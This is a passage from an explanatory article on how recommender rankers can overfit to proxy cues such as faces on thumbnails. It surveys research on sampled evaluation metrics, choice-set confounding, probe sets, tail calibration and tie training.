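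Neither proof shows which kind of error a real model has. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case. This suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails too, and an extreme score could still exist among the inputs they didn't try. A film service would have to check its own errors by asking viewers about the films its model scores highest.

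### When the error depends on the film

The results so far assume that a model is as likely to overrate a bad film as a good one. That is doubtful, because someone selling a weak film has more reason to give it a flashy thumbnail.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. In it, the true value of films follows a standard normal distribution. For middling films, with true values between −1 and 1, the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. It makes no error on other films. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails. Yet as the cut-off score rises, the expected true value of the films above it falls back to the average, because extreme scores come more often from large errors on middling films than from excellent films.

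Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high cut-off $t$, the expected value of the films above it is roughly

$$E[V \mid S > t] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; t.$$

If value varies more than error, so that $a > b$, then $a + c$ is always positive and a higher cut-off still selects better films. A negative covariance can even help, because a film whose error tends to lower its score needs a higher value to pass the cut-off.

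The condition $a > b$ is important. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the formula gives $-0.25\,t$, so films get worse as their scores rise, even though nothing has a heavy tail. This would take large errors that strongly favour bad films. The new suppliers' catalogue is similar, since most of its faces are on films with poor plots.

In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors fall on the least valuable items. Expected value then drops to its minimum as the cut-off rises, and it drops faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer once the error depends on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which expected value falls without limit because the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors. These examples prove that such outcomes are possible, but researchers designed them to produce those outcomes.

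A recommender could create this kind of dependence by changing its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the recommender has shown, and a test that underestimates the drift. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm, and the test score correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the version with the highest test score gave a satisfaction of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real services, but it does show that a test can rank most algorithms fairly well and still select a terrible one.

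### When people see only what suits them

A model can also learn the wrong weights because the recommender chose what people saw. Suppose the retrieval stage sends the ranker only films with good plots. Plot quality then can't explain which of these films a viewer picks, so a ranker trained on these choices gives it no weight, and if faces attract some extra clicks, it ranks by faces.

The resulting list looks excellent as long as retrieval removes the films with poor plots. But if engineers merge the two stages and the ranker scores the new suppliers' whole catalogue, it will favour the 550 films with faces, only 100 of which have good plots.

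Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study a broader version of this problem. Choice-set confounding arises when people have different tastes and the options they see depend on those tastes. They illustrate it with people choosing pets, a quarter of whom are cat people and the rest dog people. Cat people choose a dog 25% of the time and dog people 75% of the time, whether or not a fish is also available. But most cat people see only a cat and a dog, while most dog people also see a fish:

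| Choice set | Share of cat people who see it | Share of dog people who see it | Recorded choices of a dog | Choices if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 75% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 25% | 75% | 70% | 62.5% |

A model without data on who is choosing will learn that adding a fish to the options makes dogs more attractive. Its predictions will be right as long as the same kinds of people keep seeing the same sets, but wrong if everyone starts seeing fish. Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that choice-set confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if every individual chooses consistently. Without information about the people choosing, no amount of choice data can rule out this confounding.

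One test of the effect used artificial data with 20 items and varied how closely each person's options matched that person's tastes. As the match became closer, three common models got better at predicting choices from the same kind of sets and worse at predicting choices from random sets. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only the improvement. A fourth model, which had full data on people's tastes and the right mathematical form, remained accurate on random sets.

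Hotel searches on Expedia may be an example of this. Researchers reweighted the data to estimate what people would choose if the search results didn't depend on who was searching. In all four of their models, a high price then put people off much less. They think this is because Expedia already shows people hotels in suitable places with suitable ratings, so people often pick the cheapest, and price looks more important than it would in a random list. They had no real choices from random lists to check this against. The reweighting also assumes that they knew the relevant information about each searcher, such as party size, but Expedia's system may have used more.

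The problem is worse if nobody recorded the options. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that a person's choice reveals nothing about their preferences if they had only one option, but shows that they preferred what they chose to all the alternatives if they had every feasible option. Most choices fall in between. If researchers assume only that everyone had at least some minimum number of options, the data can usually narrow preferences to a range but not identify them exactly.

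They applied this to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that a household pays itself. The model could explain those choices only if more than three in four households had considered just some of the available deductibles. With that allowance, the data were consistent with households being only slightly averse to risk, whereas some earlier studies had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. A film service could distort its estimates in the same way by assuming that users consider the whole catalogue.

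### What the score leaves out

A list has limited places, and a viewer has limited time. A service that ranks items by a score will therefore sacrifice things the viewer cares about but the score leaves out, in exchange for whatever the score includes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a content recommender as its example. The recommender's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they count the total benefit as the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the system maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality.

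The effect is easy to calculate if none of the amounts can fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total benefit rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score will be at its minimum. If one were not, the system could lower it further to raise a feature that the score counts.

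A small candidate set limits how much a recommender can reduce a feature that its score omits, such as diversity. If a service has ten candidates for ten places, its score can change only their order, so diversity across the list stays the same. With 10,000 candidates, the service can fill every place with whatever scores highest, even if the list becomes less diverse. The omitted feature may therefore seem safe in a small test because the service has too few candidates to reduce it.

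Minimising an omitted feature isn't necessarily bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which maximising any incomplete score eventually makes people worse off without limit. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this holds only if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough, which it may not be. In the example above, a service that starts with 3 of everything has a total benefit of 12, so ending at 14.1 would be an improvement. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete score can clearly do harm in those cases too.

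Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the score must then eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. The service that starts with a total benefit of 18 meets this condition, because even the best possible list with no diversity has a total benefit of 17.3.

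This is a better test for an investigator because it compares the result with what users have now. But it covers only the end point of maximisation and, as Neth acknowledges, does not show how soon the harm begins. A real service may stop well before the end point, perhaps near the point where the total benefit is highest.

### When a wider set does no harm

A model that ranks by the viewer's reasons still works with the new suppliers' films. If it scores plots correctly and gives faces no weight, it ranks films with good plots first in either catalogue, and viewers click on half of what it shows them.

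A larger catalogue can improve the recommendations of a model that relies on faces, if faces are still associated with good plots among the added films. The model then has more good films to choose from, and with independent normal errors the value of its top choice keeps rising. The shortfall from the best available film also grows, but a viewer has little reason to complain when the value of the film she gets rises from 1.09 to 2.72.

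Widening the set of films is safest when a few are far better than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if true value and the error in the score both follow power laws, and value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top items approaches 1. The highest scores then go mostly to exceptionally good films.

An incomplete score can also be harmless if it favours the best trade-off. In one of Neth's examples, two features share a budget of 5, and a unit of the second is worth twice as much as a unit of the first. Maximising a score that counts only the second feature puts the whole budget into that feature, which is also the best allocation.

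Finally, adding films to the catalogue doesn't change what viewers see if the retrieval stage never selects those films. The ranker's weights may be badly wrong for them without anyone noticing until a change to retrieval adds them to the candidate set.

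## Testing a recommender on a wider set of items

A ranker's errors can stay hidden as long as the films that would reveal them are never tested or shown to users. An investigator can look for such films by scoring more films, which takes only computing time, or by building a special set, which takes some staff time. The other tests need users' attention, so it makes sense to leave them until later.

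### Scoring the whole catalogue

To test a ranker without live users, researchers usually hold back a film that each viewer chose and check how high the model ranks it among films the viewer didn't choose. Ranking the full catalogue for every viewer is slow, so in many studies the model ranks only the held-back film and a random sample of others, called decoys. The resulting score is called a sampled metric.

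The number of decoys can decide which model wins. Suppose that ten films in a catalogue of 10,000 have misleading thumbnails. A rare-error model puts those ten above everything else but otherwise ranks perfectly, so every viewer's held-back film comes 11th. A hit-or-miss model puts the held-back film first for half of the viewers and 5,000th for the rest. The share of viewers whose held-back film comes first is then:

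| Decoys | Rare-error model | Hit-or-miss model |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 91% | 50% |
| 500 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 50% |
| All 9,999 | 0% | 50% |

The rare-error model wins easily when the test uses 99 decoys, because the sample usually contains none of the misleading films. On the full catalogue, the model would fill every viewer's top ten with those films.

Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, which summarises their 2020 paper, show that this problem affects most of the usual measures. If a film's true rank is $r$ in a catalogue of $n$, its average rank among $m$ random decoys is

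$$1 + m\,\frac{r-1}{n-1}.$$

If a test ranks a wanted film against 99 decoys drawn at random from a catalogue of 10,000, a film that the model ranks 100th in the full catalogue will come about second on average. A model can therefore appear to put a wanted film in every user's top ten even if it never does so when ranking the full catalogue.

In one example, a recommender scored ten times as high as its two rivals on the full catalogue, measured by the average of one divided by the wanted item's rank. When the wanted item was ranked against only a sample of decoys, the same recommender came second with fewer than 50 decoys, last with about 200 and first with about 500. In a comparison of real algorithms on MovieLens film ratings, the worst one looked best on measures that emphasise the top of the list. Repeating the test with new decoys wouldn't have helped, because the error was a bias,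 not random noise.

A simple correction inverts the formula to estimate the true rank from the rank in the sample. Krichene and Rendle found that this identified the better algorithm more often, although the estimates were noisier. But with 99 decoys, the estimated rank can only be 1, 102, 203 and so on. A film whose true rank is 30 has no decoy above it about 75% of the time, so its estimated rank is usually 1. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this weakness at the top of the list a "blind spot".

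Later studies found similar problems with other models. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) ranked eight algorithms on 23 kinds of Amazon product. For accuracy in the top ten, the correlation between the sampled and full results averaged 0.67 with ten random decoys and 0.80 with 100. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) tested four neural networks on five datasets. Neither random decoys nor decoys weighted by popularity ranked the models in the same order as the full results on any dataset, though a single swap was enough to count as a failure.

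### When the full catalogue gives a worse estimate

The log doesn't record every film a viewer would like, and ranking every film doesn't solve this problem. If a model ranks a film the viewer hasn't seen but would love above the held-back one, the test counts this as an error. A full catalogue contains more such films than a sample does.

Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, measured the effect with simulated users whose preferences they knew completely. They included only some of those preferences in the log, favouring popular items. Tests on the full catalogue underestimated the quality of every algorithm, while tests on samples of 1,000 decoys gave estimates closer to the truth. The order of the algorithms stayed the same in this simulation, but the size of the error differed between them, so the order could change in other cases.

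Random decoys also let a model do well by recognising popular films, whatever the viewer's reasons for choosing them. The held-back films are mostly popular, since people choose popular films more often, while most films in a random sample are obscure. Drawing popular films as decoys more often reduces this advantage. Cañamares and Castells (2020), in *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, found that the smallest candidate sets badly distorted comparisons, but the largest might not be ideal either.

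The best choice also depends on what the test is supposed to predict. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked 97 versions of common recommenders using ordinary tests on MovieLens, and compared the results with rankings based on how interested 51 users said they were in particular films. For films in the top ten that users were very interested in seeing, the best agreement was a Kendall's tau of 0.29, using 1,000 popularity-weighted decoys. The full catalogue gave nearly the same agreement, 0.26, with otherwise identical settings. For the top 100, agreement reached 0.43 with the full catalogue.

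The two versions that ranked highest by users' stated interest placed only 40th and 38th in the ordinary test that had achieved 0.43. The users had judged only films that some algorithm had recommended, so their answers weren't a complete record of their preferences either. Still, these results suggest that a better choice of decoys won't make clicks and past ratings a good substitute for asking people.

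An investigator should have the model score the full catalogue to see which films it ranks highest, without assuming that every high-ranked film a viewer didn't choose is a mistake. Even a simple count can help. If 55% of all thumbnails have a face but 95% of those in the model's top ten for each viewer do, the model is relying either on faces or on something that goes with them.

### Probe sets

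A probe set is a small group of items chosen to have either the cue or the reason, but not both. The film service can draw its probe set from its original catalogue, which contains 100 films with good plots and no face on the thumbnail, and 100 with poor plots and a face. The people who judge the plots shouldn't see the thumbnails, because a face may influence their verdicts too.

The investigator pairs each good film with a poor one and counts how often the model ranks the good film higher. For comparison, the investigator does the same with pairs in which only the good film has a face. The models from the earlier table of plot labels would get these results, counting a tie as half:

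| Data on plots | Right when the good film has the face | Right when the poor film has the face |
|---|---|---|
| Every label right | 100% | 100% |
| 95% of labels right | 99.8% | 90% |
| 80% of labels right | 98% | 32% |
| No labels | 100% | 0% |

All four models do very well on the pairs where face and plot agree. The difference between the columns shows how much a model relies on faces. Wrong labels alone can't explain this difference, since a model that used only the 80% accurate labels would be right 80% of the time in both columns. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each figure is at most 5 percentage points, so even a small probe set would be enough to identify the two worst models.

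If the catalogue has too few suitable films, the service can edit thumbnails, but it has to make sure the edit changes only the cue. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, had a similar problem with a model that scores answers to maths questions. When they gave it the answers without the questions, choosing the highest-scoring of 256 answers gave worse results than choosing the highest-scoring of four. When they kept the usual format and masked only the question's text, they no longer found a clear fall, so the earlier fall may have been partly due to the change of format, not only to the missing question.

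A probe set can reveal a model's reliance only on cues that someone thought to test. It also contains far more conflicts between the cue and viewers' stated preferences than the catalogue does, so it shows whether the model relies on faces but not how often viewers get a worse film as a result.

### Showing a few films at random

To learn how viewers would respond to films it never shows them, the service can fill a small share of the places in its lists with films drawn at random from the catalogue. Neither scoring the catalogue nor using a probe set measures these responses. Showing the usual films in random order would measure the effect of position but wouldn't add new films.

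A recommender's measured performance can change considerably when it is tested on items that people didn't choose themselves. Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, used ratings of coats by 290 people. They trained a model on ratings of coats that people had chosen, then tested it on more of those ratings and on ratings of randomly assigned coats. On the chosen coats, the model found 70% of those that people rated highly, and 45% of its positive predictions were correct. On the random coats, it found only 22%, but 66% of its positive predictions were correct. Its ability to rank a liked coat above a disliked one differed much less, so someone who looked only at that measure could have missed the change.

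In the film example, viewers click on 42% of the films the service's model picks, compared with 30% of random films. If random films take 1% of the places, total clicks fall by about 0.3%. In a large real catalogue, most films will suit few people, and the loss could approach 1% of clicks. These averages understate the effect on some viewers. With ten films per list, up to one list in ten would contain a random film, and someone who sees several bad ones may trust the service less. Khatami and colleagues describe live tests in general as costly, slow and risky for users' experience.

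The service can reduce the harm to viewers by excluding films that are unsafe or unsuitable for their age, but it shouldn't exclude films because the model scores them low, since it is testing those scores. It can also stop the test early if the error is large. Among the new suppliers' films, viewers click on 17% of those with faces and 46% of those without. With 100 random exposures of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the 29-point gap would be obvious.

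Researchers can collect data on nearly every pairing of user and item when the items are very short. KuaiRec, a dataset from Kuaishou, covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, and records how much of the video the user watched for 99.6% of the possible pairs. Collecting the same data for that many films would be infeasible because they take too long to watch.

### The same films among different competitors

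A film's click rate also depends on what the service shows beside it. A viewer will usually pass over a decent film shown with three excellent ones and choose it when it is shown with three poor ones, though they like it equally in both cases. A robust model should rank the film the same whichever set of choices it learned from.

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) tested this with 500 simulated users and 500 items. Users chose repeatedly from sets of four. The same 25 randomly selected items appeared only with competitors from the most popular fifth of the catalogue in one version of the data, and only with competitors from the least popular fifth in the other. Krause and Oosterhuis trained each model on both versions and compared the average ranks it gave to the 25 items.

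All the models took account of which alternatives a user saw, but they made different assumptions about the random part of people's choices. The standard choice model, multinomial logit, assumes that adding a competitor reduces every other option's chances in the same proportion. The exponomial model assumes that weaker options lose proportionally more. The researchers' own model estimates the pattern from the data. The sizes of the shifts in average rank were:

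| How the simulated users chose | Logit | Exponomial | Estimated from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the logit model assumes | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| As the exponomial model assumes | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| In a way that neither assumes | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model that estimated the pattern was the most stable in every case, though its ranks still shifted by 1.6 places in one of them. The logit and exponomial models shifted even when their assumptions were true, so a shift doesn't prove that a model's assumptions about how people choose are wrong. Showing the 25 items nearly twice as often, without changing the strength of their competitors, moved their average rank by less than one place in every model.

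The result comes entirely from artificial data, with up to 500 choices per user and a complete record of the alternatives. But a service could run the same test by showing all its users the same few films, placed among popular titles for a random half of them and among unpopular titles for the other half. It would then train a copy of its model on each half's choices and compare how the two copies rank those films.

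### Why a random audit misses rare films

As mentioned earlier, an investigator needs about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding a misleading thumbnail that only one film in 1,000 has. The exact figure is the $n$ for which $1 - 0.999^n = 0.95$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.$$

Even if a wider test set includes a misleading film, one film among 3,000 would barely change any average, so someone would also have to notice it. An investigator who asks users to judge the films the recommender scores highest may find several misleading ones immediately.

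### Judging the films with the highest scores

For this test, the service ranks the whole catalogue for each viewer and divides the ranking into bands that get narrower towards the top. It draws a film from each band, shuffles the films and asks the viewer whether she wants to see each one, without telling her its score. Plotting the answers against score rank shows whether higher-scoring films remain better all the way up. Suppose that 500 viewers give these answers:

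| Place in the model's ranking | Share of films wanted |
|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 15% |
| Top 10% to top 1% | 45% |
| Top 1% to top 0.1% | 62% |
| Top 0.1% | 38% |

The standard error of each figure is at most about 2 percentage points, so the fall in the last band isn't due to chance. The model is still good at separating most wanted films from unwanted ones. But the service shows only ten of the 10,000 films in the catalogue, and a test that averaged over all of them would hardly register a fault in those ten.

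The same answers can show how many candidates the model can safely choose from. Let $Q(u)$ be the average value of films at position $u$ in the ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. If the service picks the highest-scoring of $N$ films drawn at random, the expected value of its choice is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight near the top of the range as $N$ grows. Given the answers in the table, viewers want the chosen film 36% of the time with 10 candidates, 53% with 100, 47% with 1,000 and 38% with 10,000. Testing only 10 and 100 candidates would have made it look as if more were always better. Real retrieval doesn't draw films at random, so the service should check where the percentage starts to fall on its own candidate sets.

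Gui and colleagues developed a test of this kind, called tail calibration, for systems that generate many answers to a question and return the one a model scores highest. They subtract the average quality of all answers from the average quality of the highest-scoring ones. If the result is negative, the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. They use half of the data to look for this fault and choose a limit on the number of answers, and the other half to check whether the limit helps.

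The main test with public data covered 13 scoring models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving coding. The limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points in those six, compared with always choosing from 32, and by less than 1 point across all 65. A simpler method that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers did almost as well.

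Tail calibration was also not clearly better than an ordinary measure of accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Both predicted very well where a limit would help, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Tail calibration does, however, show how many candidates it takes for the fault to matter. The spread of the highest scores alone was a poor predictor of where a limit would help, so an investigator still has to collect judgements of quality.

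These experiments used answers written by language models rather than recommendations. A viewer's judgement of a film she hasn't seen is less reliable than a computer's check of whether code works. A striking thumbnail may influence her judgement too, so she should judge from a description without the thumbnail. The test also can't rule out a fall beyond the number of candidates examined. A recommendation service can reduce this problem by ranking its whole catalogue, but it has to repeat the test when the catalogue grows.

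### Signs that a test was too narrow

One warning sign is that changing the number of decoys changes which of two models scores higher, as in the example of the misleading thumbnails. *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, a 2026 paper on networks that change over time, avoids this problem by ranking every possible item, so the choice of decoys can't affect the comparison. Another sign is that a list of the most popular films scores almost as well as a personalised model. The test may be rewarding popularity, or the model may have learned little about individual tastes.

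The investigator should also count how many test films have the cue or the reason but not both, because a test with very few such films can't separate the two. They should also check how many of the films in viewers' top tens were in the test. If most weren't, the results are weak evidence of what viewers will see.

Researchers sometimes prepare data in ways that make a test easier. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) criticises both general claims based on heavily filtered data and tests that let information from later dates into training. A common filter removes users and items with few recorded choices, and Parajuli and colleagues warn that this can improve results by leaving out the people algorithms serve worst. A service that tests only on its most active viewers may not know how well it serves new ones.

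A test that found no failures may have been too small. If an investigator checks 300 random films and none has a misleading thumbnail, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which is 100 films in a catalogue of 10,000. If the share of wanted films is still rising in the highest band that viewers judged, the test hasn't shown whether that share falls in higher bands.

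## Training a recommender to follow users' reasons

An audit might find that the film service's ranker puts films with a face on the thumbnail above films with better plots. The service needs different training data if faces only tend to appear on films with good plots, but a different training target if the faces themselves attract clicks.

Most remedies also deal with only some proxies. Inverse propensity weighting, for example, corrects clicks for a film's place in the list but not for its thumbnail.

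### Adding pairs of equally good films

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed tie training for models that learn from pairs. The method changes only the data. The service adds pairs of items that have the same true value but differ in a cue, and picks each "winner" by coin toss.

When two films have equally good plots but only the first has a face, a model whose score rises by 1.19 for a face, as in the earlier example without plot data, gives the first film a 77% chance of winning. If the coin picks the first film, training pushes the weight on faces up in proportion to the model's error, which is 0.23, and if it picks the second, training pushes the weight down in proportion to an error of 0.77. The average push is 0.27 downwards. As the weight falls, the two pushes become more equal, and they cancel when it reaches zero, so ties don't give faces a negative weight.

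For a tie with a score difference of $m$, the average penalty over the two outcomes is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})\big].$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model scores both films the same. The gradient for the weight on plots is zero because the two plots are equally good.

The effect depends on how many ties the service adds. Suppose that a share $t$ of all training pairs are ties, and that tied films differ in the cue about as much as other pairs do. The earlier formula for a cue's weight then implies that the cue keeps this fraction of it:

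$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{t}{(1-t)(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between differences in the cue and differences in the reason across the ordinary pairs. With 30% ties, a cue uncorrelated with the reason keeps 70% of its weight, and one with a correlation of 0.9 keeps 31%. Ties therefore help most when the cue and the reason are hardest to separate in the ordinary data. Like the earlier formula, this one holds only when differences in score are small.

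The film service can make a tie most easily by using one film with two thumbnails, since the plot is the same in both. These pairs can reduce only the weight on cues in the thumbnail. Two different films that careful judges rate as equal will differ in many other ways too, so pairing them can reduce the weight on cues that nobody has thought of.

The service can't identify equally good films by looking for equal click rates, because a face may have attracted extra clicks to the one with the weaker plot. It should also let judges answer "about equal". If they have to choose between two films they find equally good, they may choose based on the face, and training on those choices would increase the weight the recommender gives to faces.

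Another option is to add pairs in which the film without a face is better. When the weight on faces is already small, these pairs lower it more strongly than ties do. But they keep lowering it after it reaches zero, so too many of them would teach the model to avoid faces. The service can also build them only for cues it knows about.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tried ties on the language model that chose between invented hotels. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size, had followed quality almost perfectly in training. The model then chose the better hotel this often:

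| Training data | Details still follow quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details follow quality in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in the details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in the details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training pairs in total, but that can't explain why ties with large differences helped more than the same number of ties with small differences.

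### Choosing which ties to use

A tie to which the model already gives equal scores teaches it nothing. In October 2026, Moya and colleagues proposed choosing the ties with the largest difference in score. For a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of features, they prove that the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right).$$

By this measure, a tie with a score difference of 1.19 is worth about 14 times as much as one with a difference of 0.3. The proof assumes that cues vary among the ties in the same way as in the ordinary data, and that the service adds only a few ties. The rule takes little computation, since the service only has to score each film. A more exact method estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on cues, but it takes much more computation and did no better in most of the experiments.

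In the hotel task, 500 ties with large score differences raised accuracy under reversed correlations to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. A second task used pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which the safe answer usually had more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the large-difference ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage of selecting ties by score difference shrank as the selection grew to include most of the available ties.

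The rule is risky if some of the ties aren't real. Suppose judges rate two films as equal, but one has a better plot and the model scores it much higher for that reason. The rule will pick this pair because the difference in score is large, and training will reduce the weight on plot. The experiments avoided this problem because the researchers made each tie by changing only the irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data and how many to use.

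All this evidence comes from artificial data and small language models trained on preferences. It doesn't show what tie training would do in a deployed recommender, where the correlations are weaker and most of the data are clicks.

### What the model loses with the cue

Removing a cue can make recommendations worse if the model has poor data on the reason. Consider the earlier model with 80% accurate plot labels, which gives equal weight to the label and the face. Its top films have both a good label and a face. In the original catalogue, 94% of such films have good plots, but among the new suppliers' films only 47% do. A model that used the label alone would pick films with good plots 80% of the time in both catalogues. The click rates on their top films would be:

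| The model uses | Original catalogue | New suppliers' films |
|---|---|---|
| Label and face | 48% | 29% |
| Label only | 42% | 42% |

The service gives up six points on films it knows well and gains 13 on the others. Better plot data would remove most of this trade-off. With 95% accurate labels, a model that ignored faces would get clicks on 48% of its top films in both catalogues. A service whose model has no plot data should collect some before adding ties, because the model would have nothing to rank by once it ignored faces.

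### Removing traces of who saw an item

A service can also change how its model represents items. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) present one such method, which they tested at Spotify. The method assumes that each item has a causal part, which affects what the user does, and a non-causal part, which is only correlated with the kind of user who was shown the item.

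Suppose an earlier ranker showed films with blue thumbnails mostly to horror fans. A model could then treat a blue thumbnail as a sign that the viewer likes horror, even though the colour doesn't affect anyone's choice. When the service starts showing blue thumbnails to everyone, that sign becomes misleading.

Let $g$ be the model's description of an item, $Z$ the information about the user and the occasion, and $Y$ the outcome, such as a click. Training tries to maximise

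$$I(g; Y \mid Z) - \lambda\, I(g; Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards descriptions that help to predict the outcome for a known user. The second penalises descriptions that reveal who the user is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a second network tries to match items to the users who saw them, and the ranker learns descriptions that make this difficult. The ranker still receives the information about the user separately, so it can go on making personal recommendations.

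Felekis and colleagues prove that removing the non-causal part improves this objective if that part has no effect on the outcome and contains information about the user that the causal part doesn't. They also assume that the log records every factor that influenced both what people saw and what they did, which they concede is almost certainly false at Spotify.

The test of the method used real user and video data from Kuaishou, with artificial clicks and an added irrelevant feature that correlated with certain kinds of user. Each model's score was how often it ranked a clicked video above an unclicked one. When the irrelevant feature was randomized, an ordinary model's score fell from 72.5% to 69.1%, while the new model's stayed at about 72%.

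In a two-week test on Spotify playlists with millions of users, the method increased track streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. The new and old models had performed about equally in tests on logged data, so Spotify would have had no reason to switch based on those tests alone. Fewer skips suggest that the songs suited listeners better, but listeners were not asked whether they did.

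The method wouldn't stop the film service from favoring faces. If faces attract clicks, they belong to the causal part by definition. If faces merely accompany good plots because designers put them there, they carry no information about the viewer, and the penalty doesn't affect them.

A strong penalty can also remove a real reason for liking a film. Slow films attract a particular kind of viewer, so a description that includes slow pace reveals something about who is watching. Felekis and colleagues recommend increasing the penalty only while accuracy on logged data stays close to the ordinary model's.

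### Labels for items nobody saw

Rankers learn from items that users saw but have to score many that nobody saw. At Kuaishou, the pre-ranking stage cuts about 4,500 videos to 600 for each request. *DUET* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Kuaishou training data in which users had seen only about one candidate in 77.

The system trains two models with the same design but different random starting weights. Both learn from real clicks on the videos that users saw. For videos that users didn't see, each model learns from the other's predictions, which serve as pseudo-labels, or substitutes for missing feedback. An extra penalty keeps the two models from diverging too much. The models are meant to correct some of each other's mistakes.

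In a two-week live test, total watch time rose by 0.195% on Kuaishou and 0.061% on its lighter version, and users of the main app saw slightly more new kinds of video. The new models also consider all the candidates together instead of scoring each one separately, which may account for some of these gains. In tests on logged data, removing the exchange of pseudo-labels reduced performance the most.

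Two models can correct each other's random errors, but they are likely to share any error that comes from the log. If both have learned that viewers click on 42% of films with faces, both will predict that rate for the new suppliers' films, although viewers would click on only 17% of them. The penalty for disagreement won't correct this error, because the models agree.

Bi, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Pseudo-Labeling for Pre-Ranking with LLMs*, object to using a ranker's own scores as labels, because a ranker trained on items people saw passes on the biases of that selection. Their system at the Chinese shopping service Taobao instead uses a language model, which reads the products a shopper has clicked on or bought and predicts up to 32 that might come next. A separate network, which doesn't learn from clicks, compares the images and text of the predicted products with those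 of each unseen product. The closest match determines the unseen product's label, and labels count for less in training when the predictions seem unreliable.

In a two-week test on Taobao's home page, the system raised click-through rate by 3.07% and the rate at which clicks led to purchases by 2.51%. The ten most common product categories fell from 70.8% of recommendations to 45.9%, so people saw a wider range of products.

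The labels are fairly weak. When Bi and colleagues applied the labelling method to products that shoppers had seen, it labelled clicked products higher than unclicked ones about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranker trained only on these labels did far worse than one that also used real clicks.

Labels described as unbiased can still reflect a cue, because the predictions start from past clicks and the comparison includes images. If a viewer has clicked on many films because of faces in their thumbnails, a similar system at the film service might predict more such films and then give high labels to unseen films with similar thumbnails. An investigator can check this by changing only the thumbnail of an unseen film and recalculating its label. The service should also compare the labels with what viewers do when it shows them randomly chosen films.

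### Separating habit from interest

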